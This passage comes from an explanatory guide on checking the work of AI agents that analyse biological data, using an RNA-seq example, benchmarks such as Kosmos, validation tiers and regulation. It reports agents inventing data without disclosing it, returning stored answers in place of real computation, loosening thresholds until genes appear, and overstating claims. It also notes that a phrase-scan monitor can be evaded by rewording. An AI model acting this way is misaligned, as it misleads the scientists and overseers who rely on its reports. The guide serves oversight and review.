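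The reviewing model also rejected 40 of 69 changes in which nobody had planted a defect. Most of these objections identified real weaknesses, usually incomplete tests, but rejections still take time, and the agent has only five attempts to get a tool accepted. If defects were rare, most rejections would be of sound tools, as with a monitor's alarms, but the model would accept very few defective ones. A laboratory that finds the rejections too frequent could choose another reviewing model, but it would probably catch fewer defects. The eight models in the comparison caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 changes without a planted defect.

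The review caught 46 of the 47 planted defects, but it would probably do less well elsewhere. Eleven of the defects came from objections that reviewing models had raised during earlier analyses, so a model had already caught each of them once. Verdicts also varied between attempts. In a repeat of the experiment with one automatic check turned off, the reviewing model rejected the one defect it had accepted before.

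The scan for suspicious phrases is the easiest check to get around, because an agent could often pass it by changing the wording. It also caused most of the automatic rejections in the project's records, many of them false alarms. It costs almost nothing, but it should never be the main defense. For the RNA analysis, a review by another company's model is probably worth paying for whenever the agent writes its own statistical code.

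### Reviewing the RNA analysis

Suppose the RNA run has finished and, according to its report, treatment changes the expression of 31 genes. One of them is IL6, a gene involved in inflammation, whose expression rises 2.8-fold. The reviewer has the report, the plan, the log, the final code and the raw reads. Five checks cover the main ways the result could be invented or a flaw hidden.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
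|---|---|---|
| Trace three numbers to the raw reads | Numbers with no source or from the wrong row | An invented number that the reviewer did not choose |
| Rerun the code in a clean environment | Tables edited by hand and files that exist only in the agent's folder | Results typed into the code |
| Shuffle the treatment labels | Code that finds effects in noise | A real difference that the treatment did not cause |
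| Feed in an empty file | Results that do not depend on the data | Invented values for part of a file |
| Read the failed attempts | Selective reporting and ignored flaws | Anything the harness did not record |

For the first check, the reviewer should choose the headline number, a number that supports the biological conclusion, and one at random. To trace the figure for IL6, the reviewer finds its row in the gene table, then its row in the count matrix. After correction for sequencing depth, the average counts might look like this:

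| | Treated | Untreated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 280 (4 samples) | 100 (2 samples) | 2.8 |
| Batch 2 | 140 (2 samples) | 50 (4 samples) | 2.8 |
| All samples together | 233 | 67 | 3.5 |

The ratio within each batch matches the report. A reviewer who averaged all twelve samples together would get 3.5 and might wrongly accuse the agent of an error. (With real data, DESeq2's estimate would be close, but not identical, to the within-batch ratios.) The reviewer then counts the IL6 reads in one sample's alignment file, realigns that sample from its raw reads, and compares the raw file's checksum with the one from the sequencing facility.

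Tracing three randomly chosen numbers will probably catch widespread invention but can easily miss an isolated case. If half the numbers in a report are invented, three random picks have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.5³) of including at least one of them. If a tenth are invented, the chance is only 27 percent, and the reviewer would have to trace 29 numbers to raise it to 95 percent. This is a good reason to have a validator check every number automatically and have the reviewer trace only a few back to their source.

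The rerun should start in a new container with the recorded software, the raw reads, the reference files and the final code. The container should have no access to the agent's working folder or the internet. If the rerun produces a different gene list, the original run probably relied on a leftover file or an edit that isn't in the code.

A matching list doesn't prove that the code calculated it. In one of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent's program contained a real search for the best solution, but by default it skipped the search and returned a stored answer. Rerunning that program would reproduce the answer. The reviewer can test for this by changing an input. For example, doubling the IL6 counts in the treated samples should roughly double the reported increase.

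There are 225 ways to arrange the treatment labels within the batches, including the real one, so the reviewer can run the analysis on all of them. If 20 of the 225 give at least as many genes as the report claims, the p-value is 20/225, or about 9 percent, and the length of the list is weak evidence of a treatment effect. The smallest possible p-value is 1/225, or about 0.4 percent.

The shuffled runs have to repeat any choice the agent made after seeing its results. In this run, the agent moved from a 5 to a 10 percent threshold because few genes had passed, so a shuffled run in which few genes pass at 5 percent should also be tried at 10 percent. Shuffling also assumes that the samples are independent. Zhou, who used it to look for a delay between two X-ray signals, warns that it can understate the role of chance when measurements close together in time are related. Several samples from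 one donor would cause a similar problem here.

The reviewer can test the agent by giving a new session a shuffled sample sheet and the usual instructions. A reliable agent should normally report few or no significant genes. If it removes samples or loosens thresholds until some appear, it may have done the same with the real data.

The empty-file check also has a version for the code and one for the agent. Given a count matrix with headings but no counts, the code should stop with a clear error and write no gene table. The early ClawBio routine that recommended drug doses from an empty file would have failed this test. Given the same matrix, a new session of the agent should report that the data are missing. The reviewer should repeat the agent test several times, because the models in SciIntegrity-Bench disclosed their invented data in some runs but not in others. If an agent invents data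 without disclosing it in a third of runs, a single trial would usually miss the problem, while three trials would catch it about 70 percent of the time (1 − (2/3)³). Blanking the counts for one sample is a useful extra test, since an agent may recognize an empty file but still invent values to fill a gap.

Reading the failed attempts takes the most judgment, but the reviewer doesn't have to read the whole log. The reviewer should start with a list of every statistical test the agent ran, with its samples, formula and threshold. Here the list would show that the planned test found nine genes and that the 31 came from a later attempt with a looser threshold. The report should give nine as the main result and describe the 31 as exploratory. The reviewer can then look for places where the agent created a new data file after a failed download or an unreadable file, because agents tend to invent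 data there.

Next, the reviewer checks whether the agent dealt with each serious flaw listed in its self-review by fixing the problem, withdrawing the claim or stating the limitation next to the result. A warning near the end of the report isn't enough if the abstract omits it.

If a number in a report turns out to be invented, correcting it still leaves all the others in doubt. The laboratory should set the report aside and repeat the analysis from the last files that someone has verified.

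## Approving the biological conclusion

After those checks, a reviewer can be fairly confident that the numbers in the RNA report came from the data, but the claim that the treatment triggers inflammation could still be false. Ang and colleagues list several analyses that run without an error but support a false conclusion, such as a survival analysis whose author chose the patient groups after seeing who survived. People made these mistakes long before AI agents existed, but they are easier to miss when an agent both runs the analysis and writes the interpretation.

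### Treating cells as independent samples

Suppose the laboratory follows up with single-cell sequencing of 1,000 cells from each of six donors, three treated and three untreated. The resulting table has 6,000 rows, and a statistical test will run on it as if it held 6,000 independent samples. But cells from one donor share that donor's genes, health and handling on the day, so they resemble one another. The within-donor correlation, ρ, is the share of a gene's total variation that comes from differences between donors. As with repeated pilot runs on one dataset, this correlation increases the variance of an average:

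variance multiplier = 1 + (cells per donor − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9. The standard error grows by the square root of that, so the true value is about 10 times the reported one.

Suppose a gene's expression is 0.2 standard deviations higher in the treated cells. Treating the cells as independent gives a standard error of √(1/3,000 + 1/3,000) = 0.026, so the difference is 7.7 standard errors from zero and appears highly significant. The correct standard error is 0.26, so the difference is actually less than one standard error from zero, and with six donors the p-value is about 0.48.

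The last column below shows how many genes would pass a 5 percent threshold if the treatment did nothing, before any correction for testing many genes.

| Within-donor correlation | Independent cells that 6,000 are worth | Standard error too small by a factor of | Unaffected genes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 1.4 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 546 | 3.3 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 59 | 10 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 91% |

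Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to see in a plot, makes more than half of the unaffected genes look significant. Sequencing more cells hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 cells per donor raises the effective sample size only from 59 to 60. The usual remedy is to sum the counts from each donor's cells of one type into a single column and run DESeq2 on the six columns. An overseer can catch the error by asking how many samples the test used, which should be six.

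The original twelve samples could have a similar problem if they all came from one cell line. The test could then show that the treatment changes those cells, but it would provide no evidence about differences between people.

### Pathways, causes and infections

An enrichment test checks whether a list of changed genes contains more members of a pathway than expected by chance. The result depends on which genes could have been on the list. Suppose 200 genes change and nine of them belong to an inflammation pathway. The pathway has 400 of the 20,000 genes in the genome, so four would be expected on the list by chance, and the probability of nine or more is about 2 percent. But if these are immune cells, only 10,000 genes may have been active enough to test, including 360 from the pathway. The expected number is then 7.2, and the probability of nine or more is about 30 percent. The pathway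 looked enriched only because inflammation genes are already active in immune cells. The plan for the RNA run prevents this error by comparing the list with the genes tested.

Causal claims are harder to establish. If the laboratory assigned the treatment at random, a real difference between the groups is an effect of the treatment. That doesn't show that IL6 drives the other changes, or that blocking it would prevent them, because the same damage could be causing both the IL6 change and the others. In observational data from patients, the disease may also have changed the gene's activity, rather than the reverse.

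*DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tests whether agents can tell these situations apart. It simulates a biobank in which some proteins cause a disease and others only track it, and the agent can run simulated experiments that reduce a protein's level. The agents' main weakness here was choosing what to test. When two proteins shared a genetic variant that made them hard to separate, the leading agents ran the experiment on the causal one in 14 of 24 eligible cases, and they never tested the pairs in which the causal protein acted mainly over the follow-up period. They got the direction of effect right for every causal protein that they tested and then nominated. The simulation is easier than a real experiment in that most non-causal proteins give a result of exactly zero.

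Outbreak investigators face a similar gap between what the data show and what people want to know. If bacterial genomes from two patients differ by two mutations, they are closely related. If each lineage gains about two mutations a year, their common ancestor lived roughly six months ago (2 lineages × 2 mutations per year × 0.5 years = 2 mutations). Either patient could have infected the other, or both could have caught the strain from someone who wasn't sampled. To tell which happened, the investigator needs dates, ward records and samples from other patients. An agent that has just the genomes should report only that the infections are related.

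### How well agents interpret their results

In their paper *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured interpretation separately from analysis. Kosmos is Edison Scientific's agent system, which works on a dataset for up to 12 hours and writes several reports. The researchers asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports. To judge a statement about the data, a scientist had to redo the analysis without seeing Kosmos's code.

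| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Count that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Synthesis statements interpret the results or combine several of them, so they are usually what a reader takes away. With only 19 of these statements, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to 80 percent. That range is probably too narrow, because statements from the same report are not independent of each other.

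The 57.9 percent figure may also be too high, because the evaluators were told to assume that the surrounding report was correct and to judge only whether the inference was reasonable. If an interpretation rests on one data statement, and the two kinds of error are independent, the statement and the interpretation are both right only about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 = 0.50).

One of the rejected interpretations concerned fats in the brains of cooled mice. The share of polyunsaturated fats was 31.0 percent in the cooled mice and 30.0 percent in mice kept warm, and Kosmos presented this difference as a mechanism that could help preserve cell membranes in the cold. The evaluator pointed out that the untreated mice, at 30.6 percent, didn't differ from either group, and that such a small shift might not affect the membranes. Mitchener and colleagues say Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and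 to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. Their admission is more credible because they work for or with the company that built it. However, they give no comparable figure for reports by human scientists, and the system dates from 2025.

Agents show the same weakness in newer tests. *BiomniBench* (2026) has 100 data-analysis tasks based on published papers, and scores the agent's whole trajectory against a checklist that an original author or another expert helped write. Agents reliably cited real sources but fell short in method choice, biological interpretation and scientific reasoning. A reviewer who only checks that the references exist would therefore miss most of the problems. The Scripps AI Enablement catalogue lists the best published score as 73.3 out of 100, for Claude Code with Opus 4.7.

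That score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) gives a rough idea. On an early version with 15 tasks, senior pharmaceutical scientists scored 68.5, junior ones scored 48.5, and Phylo's own product, Biomni Lab, scored 65.0. The sample is very small and Phylo was grading its own product, but the results suggest that even experienced people lose many points on such a checklist. Phylo also reports that agents mixed up upregulated and downregulated genes when interpreting pathways, a mistake that an overseer can look for.

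*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* tested 15 language models and found that they described data well but did much worse at choosing assumptions and reasoning about mechanisms. In LatchBio's single-cell test, *scBench-Long* (2026), the best combination of model and harness solved 8 of the 21 problems at least once but only 2 on all three attempts. LatchBio found that agents often got the intermediate results right but drew the wrong conclusion from them. On problems about immune cells in melanoma, agents tended to rely on well-known marker genes even though the data held better evidence, including which immune cells were physically attached to tumor cells.

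A reviewer shouldn't approve a conclusion just because the work looks careful. In *BIABench* (2026), a test on microscope images, an expert scored how well agents carried out and reported each stage of their work. Those scores had essentially no correlation with whether the final result was right (−0.03). LatchBio found a somewhat stronger link, since the runs with the highest checklist scores succeeded more often, but many of them still failed. A tidy, well-documented analysis is still worth asking for because it is easier to check.

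### Three tiers of validation

How much checking a result needs depends on its use. Corpas and colleagues propose three tiers for the skills that agents run.

| Tier | Intended use | What it requires | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grade | Exploring hypotheses | Tests on normal, empty and malformed inputs; basic logs; a researcher reviews every output | The skill's author, with community review encouraged |
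| Benchmarked | Publishable analyses | All of the above, plus measured performance on public reference data, with confidence intervals and known failures | Independent benchmarking, with no named person |
| Clinical grade | Patient care and diagnosis | All of the above, plus tests at several outside sites, locked software versions, signed records and a full audit trail | Regulators and laboratory accreditation, with no named person |

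Corpas and colleagues placed four systems in this scheme: CellAtria, AutoBA, Bio-Copilot and ClawBio. All four were research grade and lacked the published multi-site evidence that clinical use would require. Corpas maintains ClawBio but didn't rate it above the others.

The proposal does not specify who signs for a particular result above the lowest tier. A laboratory can decide this itself, for instance by having the analyst sign for the computation and the principal investigator for the biological claim. For clinical tests in the United States, the law already specifies who signs.

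The tiers also rate tools, whereas an overseer has to approve a claim. A benchmarked program can identify mutations accurately, and its output can still lead to a false conclusion about who infected whom. Pham and Hy come closer to rating claims. Their five stages apply to one use of a system: an illustrative output, a demonstrated run, a computation that others can replay, a scientific evaluation of that computation, and a new experiment that tests the output. An older experiment that the agent cites counts as evidence but not as a test of the agent's claim. By this standard, the RNA analysis with its log and shuffled-label test is around the fourth stage, and the claim that "the treatment triggers inflammation" needs the fifth.

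### A second analysis, new data or an experiment

The right test depends on what could be wrong. A second analysis of the same data can settle doubts about the code or the choice of method, but resolving doubts about the samples requires different ones. A claim about what an intervention would do has to be tested by carrying out the intervention.

| Claim from the RNA analysis | What it needs before approval |
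|---|---|
| Nine genes pass the planned test in these samples | A clean rerun and a second analysis |
| The same genes change in other donors | An independent dataset |
| The treatment triggers inflammation | A laboratory measurement, such as the amount of IL-6 protein the cells release |
| IL6 drives the other changes | An experiment that blocks IL6 |
| A patient should avoid the treatment | Clinical evidence and a validated test |

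A second analysis is most useful when a different person or model works from the raw data and the plan without seeing the first result. Rerunning the same agent is a weaker test. Mitchener and colleagues checked one Kosmos claim, about proteins in neurons from people with Alzheimer's disease, by giving their data-analysis agent the same data and the claim itself five times. All five runs agreed, which shows that the calculation is stable, but runs of the same agent can share a mistake, and each run had been given the expected result.

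They tested another claim further. Kosmos had reported that, in aging mice, certain neurons lose the enzymes that keep an "eat me" signal off their surface, which could lead immune cells to remove them. In an independent dataset from another research group, the enzymes also declined, though by less. Effects often shrink in new data because people first notice them in datasets where they happen to look large. The checks covered only gene expression, not the signal on the cells or the removal of neurons by immune cells, so the proposed mechanism is still a hypothesis, although the paper says the discovery "establishes" it.

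One successful replication can mislead too. Anthropic cites a genetic variant that seemed to affect how well people respond to metformin, a diabetes drug. The finding held up in two groups of patients but not in another, and the effect shrank when researchers pooled five groups.

Before paying for new data, a reviewer can cheaply weed out weak claims by comparing them with random ones. *When AI Does Science* (2025) did this with three hypotheses that Kosmos generated in radiation biology, using randomly chosen genes as a baseline. The results were mixed. One hypothesis carried some information about patients' prognosis, but the comparison suggested that the signal wasn't unique to it. For the RNA analysis, a reviewer could draw 1,000 random lists of nine genes from those tested and count how many fit the inflammation explanation as well as the real list does.

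*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents can now produce publishable claims from existing data faster than anyone can verify them. An agent that analyzes biological data cannot check its conclusions directly against the biology, the way a coding agent can check a program by running it. The paper calls for reporting and review standards that put more pressure on authors to try to refute their own claims. Such standards seem right for claims about mechanisms, where an experiment is often the only real test. They would be excessive for a gene list that the laboratory uses only to choose its next experiment, since that experiment will test the list.

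### Which rules reach a research laboratory

Most of the binding rules start to apply when a result leaves research, either for a patient or for a regulator.

| Rule | When it applies | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| US clinical laboratory rules (CLIA) | The laboratory reports results on individual patients for their care | Research that reports no such results |
| US rules on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require the record, or it goes to the agency | Ordinary academic research |
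| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | The AI system has a listed high-risk use or is part of certain regulated products | Most basic research |

CLIA exempts research laboratories that test human samples but don't report patient-specific results. A laboratory that tells a donor's doctor about a mutation may therefore lose the exemption, even if it did the work for a study. Once CLIA applies, a laboratory that uses its own test must first establish the test's accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity. The laboratory director must also approve, sign and date each new or changed procedure before anyone uses it.

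In a 2018 guideline, the Association for Molecular Pathology and the College of American Pathologists advise each laboratory to validate its own sequencing software pipeline as a whole, under conditions close to real use, with a qualified professional in charge. Simulated data can supplement tests on human samples but can't replace them, and a significant change to any component requires further validation.

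An agent that chooses its steps anew for each patient fits these rules badly, because every run could count as a changed procedure. Corpas and colleagues say the laboratory would have to lock the versions, validate the selected configuration and keep an audit trail. In practice, the simplest approach is to let the agent help develop the pipeline, then freeze and validate the pipeline and run it on patients' samples without the agent.

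Part 11 covers electronic records that other FDA rules require, for example in a safety study that supports a new drug. It requires validated systems and time-stamped audit trails, and changes to a record must not hide earlier entries. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Each signature must belong to one individual, so an agent can't sign. The tamper-evident log described earlier would meet some of these requirements, but the laboratory would still have to validate the system that writes it.

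The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on overseeing AI. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organizations that use them to keep those logs for at least six months. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must stay aware of automation bias. None of these requirements apply yet, because an amending law moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as decisions about access to essential services, and the later one is for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment.

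Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A general coding agent like Claude Code wasn't developed solely for research, so a laboratory shouldn't assume the exemption covers it. The laboratory rarely needs the exemption, though, because finding genes that respond to a treatment isn't one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. This changes if the laboratory turns its analysis into a diagnostic product.

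So an ordinary research laboratory is mostly outside all three. It must still follow data access agreements, privacy law, its institution's rules, and the requirements of its journals and funders.

### Disclosure and responsibility

Journals agree on the main points. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says that an AI system can't be an author because it can't be responsible for the work. Authors who use AI for analysis should describe this in the methods section. *Science* also asks for the full prompt and the version of the tool. That rule suits a model that is prompted once better than an agent, whose "prompt" grows with every tool result. For an agent run, the plan, the instruction and the log entries would give readers the information the rule is presumably meant to provide.

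Funders have focused more on grant applications than on results. Since 2023, the US National Science Foundation has encouraged applicants to state how they used generative AI in a proposal, and NIH announced in 2025 that it would not accept applications substantially developed by AI. The European Commission goes further in its guidelines on generative AI in research, asking researchers to say which tools they used substantially in the research itself and holding them responsible for the output.

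It is less clear whether anyone can be responsible for an analysis that is too long to read. In an average run, Kosmos wrote 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Each run produced three or four findings with about 25 claims each, or roughly 88 claims. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a single analysis takes two hours. If redoing the analysis behind each claim takes that long, checking them all would take about 175 hours, or a month of full-time work.

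One view is that approving work one can't fully check is nothing new. Senior authors already put their names to statistics they couldn't have done and software whose code they have never read. The medical editors' criteria require an author to make sure that questions about any part of the work get investigated and resolved, not to have read every line. On this view, a good record and a willingness to answer questions are enough.

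The objection is that the older arrangement worked because somebody understood each part. A senior author who doubts a colleague's choice of model can ask the colleague, who has a reputation to lose and may remember the reason. An agent has no reputation to lose, and its explanation may have little to do with why it made the choice. Corpas and colleagues hold that someone with enough knowledge to detect errors must evaluate every result an agent produces. They also point out that agents let more people produce analyses without making more people able to judge them. If a biologist delegates the statistics to an agent because she doesn't know them, she is the only person left to approve its work.

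The objection is strong against approving a whole report but weaker against approving a few specific claims. Nobody has to publish all 88 claims. If a paper relies on five, checking those would take about ten hours, and the author can then defend each one without having read the rest of the code. The other claims should stay out of the paper or go into a supplement, labeled as unchecked. If no one in the laboratory can judge one of the five, the laboratory needs a collaborator who can.

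The approval for the RNA analysis could then look like this:

```
APPROVAL OF CONCLUSIONS (illustrative)

Approved       Nine genes change expression under treatment in these
               samples, at the planned 5 percent threshold
Basis          Clean rerun; second analysis by another analyst;
               shuffled labels
Signed         (analyst, for the computation)
               (principal investigator, for the claim)

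Exploratory    31 genes pass at 10 percent
               IL6 rises 2.8-fold

Not approved   "The treatment triggers inflammation"
Needs          IL-6 protein measured in new samples

Not for        Decisions about any patient
AI use         Agent, version and log named in the methods section
```
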